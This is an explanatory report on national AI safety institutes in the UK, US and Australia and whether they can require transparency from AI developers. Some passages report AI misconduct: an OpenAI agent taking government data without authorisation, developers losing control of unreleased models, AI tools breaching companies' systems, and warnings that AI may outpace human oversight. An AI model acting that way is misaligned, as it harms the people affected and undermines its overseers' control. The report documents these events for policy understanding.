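# National AI safety institutes in the UK, the US and Australia, and whether they can require transparency

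## What is a national AI safety institute, and what would it mean to require transparency?

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, researches their risks and advises its government on them. The UK founded the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency. Australia announced its AI Safety Institute (Australian AISI) in November 2025 as part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

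The models these institutes want to examine belong to private companies. A company may voluntarily let the government test a model, or it may do so because the law requires it, and in late 2026 all three countries were debating how much the law should require.

### Frontier models and the case for public testers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Australian government documents use much the same definition, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contrasts frontier AI with conventional tools, which perform a specific task. Being general-purpose makes a model hard to test. An engineer can test a brake against its one job, but someone testing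 a model that writes software and answers chemistry questions also has to think up the harmful uses.

The AI Security Institute compared the performance of closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's numerical parameters. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If a government fails to notice a dangerous ability in a closed model, an open-weight model may have the same ability within a year, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

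The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled them describing an acceleration that would matter a great deal for national security and people's work, and said its speed had surprised even them. The government had to make decisions about the technology even though the people best able to explain it were also selling it.

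The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select. That overstates the case, because UK AISI tests some models itself, though it tests closed models before release only when the developer agrees.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), compared the institute's task with that of the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Four inspectors, for thousands of mills, began to remedy this. The comparison is a good argument for hiring experts, but the institute's legal position is nearly the opposite of the inspectorate's. UK AISI has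 more than a hundred technical experts, but the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, as the Commons committee points out.

### From Bletchley to the international network

Sunak announced the institute at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) traces it to a Foundation Model Taskforce that had operated since April. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament described the institute's purpose as building the public sector's own capability to test models and research their safety. On the summit's opening day, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the US and China, had joined the European Union in agreeing the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration addressed the risks of frontier AI and the need to cooperate on them, but it placed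 no legal duty on developers.

At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, companies made their own safety promises and governments agreed to link their institutes in a network. The law firm HSF Kramer connects Australia's later decision to found an institute with the Seoul declaration, whose signatories pledged to cooperate more closely on AI governance.

The network dates from November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union (whose AI Office, unlike the three institutes, enforces a statute), France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not a member. After talks in San Diego in late 2025, the group changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the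 UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members compare testing methods. In 2026 they met in Seoul and completed a first guidance document, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. It covers how to define what a test is for, how to make results comparable and how to draw out a model's best performance. The guidance advises evaluators but gives them no right of access. The network also has little formal structure. A think-tank paper, IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggested that members pool money to set up a secretariat.

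### Four kinds of transparency

People who want "transparency" from AI developers may want any of four things, and a company can grant one while withholding the others.

Access means letting an outsider use the model itself. A government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Testers with access can discover things the developer has missed, but the public learns of them only if somebody publishes the findings.

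A developer can also give a government information in confidence. On 28 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis and pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives his questions and the broad conclusion he drew from these and other conversations, that AI development might soon involve little or no human input. Their answers stayed private. A company may speak more freely in confidence, but outsiders cannot check what it said.

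Publication makes information available to everyone. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. In an essay for the international network, Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method, combined with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold sensitive details. These include test questions about biological or chemical weapons and the details of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Publishing such material could help an attacker, and a later model might learn the questions in training, which would spoil the test.

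Incident reports cover what went wrong. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, took information from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal, without authorisation. OpenAI informed the government in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Altman that this was too slow, and OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response. A system card can't describe incidents that haven't happened yet, so someone has to report them afterwards, usually the company with the most to lose by doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and a coalition of other organisations complained to US Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026).

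Proposed laws tend to combine several kinds of transparency requirement. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists outside evaluation of models, incident reports to officials and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks among the duties Australia plans to impose. A law could require developers to disclose their safety frameworks without requiring outside evaluation of their models, and still be called a transparency law.

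### Advisers, regulators and ministers

An advisory body examines, reports and recommends. It sees only what others agree to show it, and if it finds a fault, it can tell the developer or the government but can't compel either to act. A regulator has powers under a statute. Within the statute's limits, it can refuse a licence or demand documents, and it can punish anyone who withholds them or ask a court to do so. An Act can also give a decision directly to a government minister, such as whether to ban an export or block a takeover. In the US, the president and the heads of departments hold similar powers.

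The OECD lists UK AISI under "Advisory bodies, offices or processes", and the Commons committee states that it "is not a regulator". The committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company reach different conclusions about safety. A developer might therefore hand over every model on time and still release one that the government's testers thought dangerous.

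An advisory institute can still achieve a good deal. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, but warns that an institute that depends on developers' goodwill could lose its access. The prime minister also listens to UK AISI. On 30 November 2026, Burnham asked it to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks.

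In the same Lords debate, one speaker said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen, and that the White House had thereby gone from no regulation to "100% control". An order to cut off some of a company's customers may be drastic, but it does not provide transparency, because it shows nobody what the model can do. The Commons committee sensibly treats the power to see a model and the power to halt its deployment as separate gaps in British law.

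Establishing an advisory institute in law does not make it a regulator. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill in June 2026 to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. The bill would protect CAISI from abolition by a later administration, but a right to demand models would need a separate provision. Australia is dividing the roles between different bodies. Its institute evaluates AI capabilities, shares information and supports timely action, according to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* says that an Office of AI coordinates the design and legislation of the country's AI standards. The new regulator that Albanese announced in November 2026 would handle enforcement.

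### Five questions about a power

Anyone who says that a public body "can require" transparency should be able to specify who may demand what, from whom, when, and with what penalty for refusal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, can specify all of these.

| Question | The FDA and a new medicine |
|---|---|
| Who may demand? | The FDA, under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
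| What? | Full reports of the trials, the drug's composition, the manufacturing method and, if the FDA wants them, samples |
| From whom? | Any company that wants to sell the drug in the US |
| At what moment? | Before sale; afterwards, within 15 days of the company learning of a serious and unexpected side effect |
| With what penalty? | No approval and so no lawful sale; seizure, an injunction or prosecution for a company that sells anyway |

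The FDA rarely has to press companies for trial data, because they want its approval and it can withhold it. Britain has no such approval requirement for frontier models, and the absence of safety evidence before release is another of the ten gaps the committee identified.

With AI, it is particularly hard to require transparency from the right companies. The committee notes that firms based in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A country can get round this as the FDA does, by applying the duty to companies that enter its market, and Australia intends its standards to apply to every frontier company that wants to operate there. This works less well for open-weight models, which people can download even if the developer has no office or customers in the country. A duty can also fall on the wrong party. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience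 Bill, still before Parliament at the end of November 2026, would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and impose tougher fines. The government's summary says the bill covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. Developing the model that carried out an attack would not by itself bring a company under those rules.

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a right to test at release comes too late for anything that goes wrong inside the company before then. For this reason, the ARI letter calls for examination before internal deployment as well.

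### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, UK AISI cannot require a developer to provide any of the four kinds of transparency, because it has no statutory powers and relies on voluntary cooperation.

As of December 2026, CAISI cannot require transparency either. The White House testing framework described in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) is voluntary, and the federal testing role described in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) is a proposal.

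As of December 2026, the Australian AISI has no power to compel disclosure, and the government plans to assign enforcement of its new standards to a separate regulator.

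## What does the UK AI Security Institute do?

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models, researches ways to make them safer and reports its findings to the British government. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has no legal powers, so its influence depends on whether ministers and developers find its work convincing enough to act on.

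### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which started with £100 million of funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June 2023, and in September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its main job was to recruit AI researchers into a civil service that employed hardly any. In November the government made the temporary taskforce a permanent institute.

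The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. For example, if a model explains how to make a pathogen more infectious, someone has to judge whether the method would work, and many of the people who could judge it may not discuss the subject in public. The argument is much weaker for other kinds of test. A private firm can measure how well a model writes software, or how often it misleads users, without any secret information.

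The founding document also argues more broadly that ministers couldn't write good rules for a technology they didn't understand, and that evidence about its risks would give international agreements a technical basis. The government wanted the new institute to examine open-source systems as well as models that companies keep behind access controls.

### What changed with the name in 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025. His department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. The department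 said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The change was smaller than the new name suggests. The institute's founding document had already put both safety and security in scope. The institute also remained interested in models that might cause harm without a criminal directing them. In a letter he placed in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He wrote that the government had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them.

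People who worry about discrimination had the most reason to feel abandoned. A model that marks down job applicants from one ethnic group does real harm, but a security institute has no particular reason to look for that kind of harm. The institute does still study AI's effects on society. It has since published large experiments in the journal *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, and in June 2026 it released a test of how models respond when users probe the models' identity as AI.

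The AI Now Institute, a US research group that is often critical of the industry, objected for different reasons. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. She argued that the models themselves have security weaknesses, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She welcomed the prospect that the institute might investigate such risks, but feared that superficial tests, presented as security work, would be used to approve the models before they were ready. She called for independent evaluation, "insulated from industry partnerships".

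The concern about independence is harder to answer. UK AISI employs former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it also tests. It needs companies' consent to see their unreleased models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Khlaaf was warning in February 2025 about what might happen, and she identified no finding that a partnership had softened. Without a law that guaranteed access, the institute would find it difficult to separate completely from industry, because it would have to test models without their owners' help.

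Her worry about a clean bill of health is partly about how other people use the results. UK AISI doesn't license models, but a military buyer could still treat a government test as a reason to trust a model, even if the test covered only biological weapons and the buyer wanted the model to analyse intelligence.

### Its place in government, its people and its money

The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a minister answers to Parliament for it. Because it is part of a ministry, Kyle could rename it and change its priorities without passing an Act, and a later minister could do the same or close it. But its staff also work inside the government they advise and can brief ministers on secret matters, which would be much harder for an outside body.

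Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the institute's directors. De Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak on AI in Downing Street, so he was close to the institute's creation. More than a hundred of its staff are technical. The institute says its special structure within government lets it operate like a start-up. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count recruitment among its successes, because it has drawn specialists into government at lower salaries than the private sector offers. They consider these specialists its most critical asset and warn against spreading them too thinly.

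The institute's yearly budget is £80 million, according to an unconfirmed figure from December 2026. The government has announced larger sums, but they cover more than the institute. The Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November 2026 that the Budget had provided another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This was in addition to £200 million from the previous Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. The announcement did not give the institute's share of either amount, so neither shows what the government spends on testing models.

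### What the staff work on

The institute divides its technical research into monitoring the development of AI, evaluating the risks to national security and public safety, and advancing solutions such as safeguards, alignment and control. Alignment research tries to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. Control research looks for ways to stop a model from doing damage even if alignment has failed, for example by having a second system check its actions.

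In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published a report on how people oversee AI systems now, how well that oversight would work on more capable models, and what might weaken it. If models become harder to oversee, government testers such as the institute will need more than the ability to query a finished product.

The institute also writes software for other testers. Its evaluation framework, Inspect, is open source, so anyone may use and adapt it. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators already do, including some in the US. Inspect may be one of the institute's more durable forms of influence, because a company can withdraw access to a model but can't take back a free tool that testers in many countries have learned to use.

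UK AISI also funds researchers outside government through the Alignment Project, a grant programme it launched in July 2025 with about £15 million from public bodies, companies and charities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list becoming a research funder among the distractions the institute should avoid, alongside leading the public sector's adoption of AI.

They would rather see the institute support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. The institute could help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could then certify the firms that met them. Their article appeared in November 2026, a few weeks after a White House request had interrupted the institute's access to new American models for 17 days, and they wanted the institute to have something to offer besides early tests. The plan is a sensible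 precaution against losing access again, but they acknowledge that it would take the institute beyond its present remit. Certifying software for customers such as hospitals would also provide no information about unreleased American models.

### Who hears about its findings

Developers are usually the first to need the institute's findings, and they see much more of them than the public does. If testers discover a way past a model's safeguards, the company can fix the weakness before criminals learn of it, but the company decides whether to do so. The best evidence that this private reporting is useful is the dozens of vulnerabilities the institute has found before release.

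Ministers receive findings through the department and sometimes pass on a warning. In 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The campaign group PauseAI cites this result alongside a remark by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that British businesses "should be worried" about the model's ability to spot flaws in IT systems. A minister's warning can reach companies that would never read a technical evaluation, so they can at least repair their own systems sooner.

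The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, receives reports of attacks on real organisations, which show whether criminals are using AI. UK AISI tests what models can do, so it can find an ability before anyone has misused it. The defence laboratory adds knowledge of military science, which the institute needs to judge some of the most dangerous capabilities.

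The institute can do less through regulators, because Britain has no regulator for frontier AI and existing regulators act under statutes written for their own fields. The Bank of England, for example, warned of risks from frontier models in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). UK AISI's research can help such a regulator understand a danger in its own field, but it doesn't give the regulator any new power to order companies to act.

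In May 2026 the institute also agreed with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings. A smaller institute can then learn from tests it lacks the staff and access to run.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed the prime minister in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The next day, he read out two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. His office published the whole letter that afternoon.

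In the first passage, the directors wrote that developers were using AI to make their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up the work. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could ever build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, explains how AI could speed up its own development. AI agents already write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, although people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A more capable model can do more of this research, which can in turn produce a still more capable model. The people who measure what models can do and develop protections against misuse might then fall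 behind. The institute adds that there are reasons why progress could slow down.

In the second passage, the directors said they were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and that the harm could be significant. The Straits Times reported that elsewhere in the letter they wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

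That last judgement is in some ways the most important, because it doesn't depend on a forecast about self-improvement. Even if AI research were never fully automated and models kept improving at the present rate, developers would still be releasing systems more powerful than the ones they had tested their safety methods on.

Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports the letter's figures on cyber-attacks. The length of cyber task that AI could complete on its own, measured by roughly how long a skilled person would need, had been doubling every eight months. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, and doubling every five months multiplies it by about 5.3.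 The institute describes the set of tasks it used as narrow, so the trend is better evidence about the skills tested than about a whole attack on a defended network.

Burnham was less guarded than his advisers. In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister finishes quoting and then says in his own words that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter. Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of the rise could come from victims getting better at recognising AI's part in an attack.

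On the same day, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and four principles for an international agreement. Under these principles, humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham suggested they might work inside the companies' laboratories. Finally, AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He hopes to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

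This is the clearest public case of the institute's advice contributing to a change in government policy. Burnham told the MPs that his intervention had come from the institute, as well as from his conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The letter can hardly have caused the whole change, since it reached him only a day earlier and he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. It more probably gave him a public, expert statement supporting a decision he and his officials were already preparing.

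In the primer, the institute discusses what actions developers could take and what evidence would help governments and the public follow the automation of AI research. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also offered its expertise to other countries and told it to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

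## What does the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do?

CAISI tests AI models for abilities that could threaten national security, writes guidance on how to test them, and is meant to be AI companies' first contact in the federal government. Like UK AISI, it can't compel a developer to cooperate, but its position inside government is weaker than UK AISI's. It has a small budget and no permanent director. Since June 2026 it has also had to share the testing of American models with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

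### From safety institute to standards centre

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The Department of Commerce, to which NIST belongs, wanted the institute to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and known harms. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). These commitments were voluntary. More than 280 organisations joined the institute's consortium, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*.

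President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, but the institute continued. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. Although the institute had no power to regulate anyone, Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

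The new mandate kept most of the technical work. CAISI would still write guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models. Its evaluations would now focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate dropped the authentication of AI-generated content and the broad reference to known harms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar shift across federal policy, from AI safety, including alignment, to security against threats such as cyber-attacks.

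Lutnick also added duties that had little to do with safety. CAISI was to assess foreign AI systems, including any backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave), and track how the US was doing in international competition. It was also to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure US dominance of international standards. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of ARI as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That description fits CAISI's testing work, but a body told to resist foreign regulation might argue against rules such as those Australia plans, which would give another government's testers more access to American models.

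In July 2025 the administration published America's AI Action Plan, a long list of tasks for federal agencies. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and to look for vulnerabilities and malign influence in adversaries' systems. It was also to study how far Chinese models reflect the Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. Unlike its British counterpart, CAISI was therefore asked to examine political speech, though only in Chinese models.

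### A third name

In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and "AI" with "SI", as far as the law allowed. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains that, for now, the new term has the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. In US government documents from late 2026, it can therefore refer to ordinary chatbots, whereas researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human.

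The centre's duties barely changed when its name did. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is Lutnick's 2025 text with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small edits. CAISI remains the easier name to use, since the centre signed all its known agreements with developers before the name changed.

The bill that would put the centre into law calls it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, also abbreviated CAISI (House Science Committee, text of 22 June 2026). Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can rewrite the centre's mandate as easily as Lutnick did.

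### Leadership, staff and money

Companies mostly adopt NIST's standards by choice, so it makes sense for NIST to house CAISI, which depends on their cooperation. Being inside NIST also puts two layers of management, NIST and the Commerce Department, between CAISI and the president.

Three people have led CAISI since April 2026. The administration reportedly pushed out the first, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI announced its largest group of agreements under Fall, who left within three months of the announcement. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November, according to ABC News.

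ABC News reports that the centre has lost staff and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The EA Crux Project says the original institute's first budget was also $10 million. If both are right, the budget has not grown, although the centre now has agreements with five developers and a programme of work on Chinese models.

The industry wants CAISI to be stronger. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. When CAISI announced its agreements in May 2026, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called it the "right institutional home" for evaluation in government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. He also praised its ability to bring companies together voluntarily. Companies have good reasons to prefer a single expert office that asks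 for access over a regulator that demands it, so their support is weak evidence that CAISI is an effective check on them.

As the "primary point of contact", CAISI is meant to let a developer deal with one office instead of many. It brings in the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, which know about particular weapons and threats. It does this through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government who can take part in CAISI's evaluations and regularly give it feedback.

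### Agreements with developers

The Safety Institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under these agreements, NIST would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not make the tests public or cover other frontier developers.

CAISI partly filled the second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memorandums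 of understanding. CAISI therefore had agreements with five developers, but not with Meta, which also builds frontier models.

CAISI has also made agreements with organisations that don't develop frontier models. It has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. It also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support evaluating AI before agencies buy it. This second agreement could give CAISI some influence that testing agreements don't, because a company that wants federal customers has a commercial reason to do well in the evaluations.

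In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six frontier developers are involved, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). By 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they kept their promises, so it was unclear whether CAISI would be involved.

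### Forty evaluations, and the question of secrecy

By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that companies had not released. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. NIST does not break the total down by developer, by subject or by whether a test took place before release. The total is respectable for an office of this size, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the evaluations were thorough.

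It is also unclear how many were classified. Lutnick directed CAISI to lead *unclassified* evaluations, and the version of his mandate on NIST's website in November 2026 still says so. But the agreements of May 2026 "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW took this to mean that the three companies' models would be tested in such environments, which goes further than NIST's wording. The announcement doesn't identify any evaluation as classified. Presumably CAISI would use a secure setting when a test relied on secrets.

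The clearest case of classified testing is a separate NSA-led programme that Trump ordered in June 2026 to measure models' hacking abilities.

### Chinese models, and what CAISI may publish

CAISI's assessments of Chinese models are the part of its work most visible to the public. It first assessed several models from DeepSeek, and continued in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It then assessed two models from Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (released on 16 June) and GLM-5.3 (released on 14 August).

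These evaluations differ from the ones CAISI performs under its agreements. DeepSeek V4 Pro and the two GLM models are open-weight, so CAISI can download and test them without asking the developer. It owes the developer no confidentiality and doesn't have to worry about losing access over an unflattering report. CAISI also asks different questions: whether a foreign model contains a backdoor, how widely it is being adopted in the US and abroad, and how far China is behind the US, as well as whether criminals could misuse the model.

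A hospital or software company considering a cheap Chinese model can learn from CAISI's measurements. However, CAISI also has a duty to promote American technology. That doesn't make its measurements wrong, but readers would trust them more easily if it published equally detailed reports on American models.

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. NIST's list of the centre's output includes GLM assessments, which can only have appeared after the reported order, so ABC News was too sweeping when it said in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". The list also includes joint work with UK AISI and a set of practices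 for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models.

On 24 November the centre asked for public comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The guide covers how to measure "uplift", which is how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. The order therefore seems to have still allowed general guidance and reports on Chinese models. Americans might learn from CAISI how to test for a dangerous ability and whether a Chinese model has it, but nothing about the models that most of them use.

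### The NSA, the White House and the new task force

No other agency has formally taken over CAISI's testing. But the NSA now makes the government's most important judgement about a model's hacking ability, and the White House has brought CAISI's staff closer to itself.

| Body | Part in testing frontier models, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| CAISI | Holds the agreements with developers; evaluates cyber, biological and chemical risks; assesses Chinese models |
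| NSA | Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", on the basis of classified tests of hacking ability |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | White House office that advises on that decision and helps to shape the voluntary testing framework |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal policy and carries out the Accord; no announced testing role |

Trump divided the cyber work among several agencies in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark. They must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can offer the government early access to the most capable models. They must consult NIST, the National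 Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, among others.

The order does not name CAISI. It requires the NSA's director to consult several officials when deciding whether a model is a covered frontier model, but NIST's director is not one of them. CAISI, the federal office with the most experience of testing unreleased commercial models, therefore has no guaranteed say in the decision. The Congressional Research Service wrote in July that the order did not make clear the proper roles for technical work such as benchmarking.

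There are reasons to give the decision to the NSA, which knows far more than NIST about real attacks on networks and can compare a model's performance with techniques it keeps secret. But it is also an intelligence agency that might want to use the capabilities it finds, so it is a less obvious choice if the aim is to tell others about them. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Biological and chemical risks remain in CAISI's mandate, and the order does not assign another agency to test for them.

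On 3 August, a White House official said the administration had settled the details of the tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that CAISI played a role in the framework but did not describe that role.

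The same report, relying on an article in the technology publication The Information, said that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. Two former officials told ABC News that by November staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

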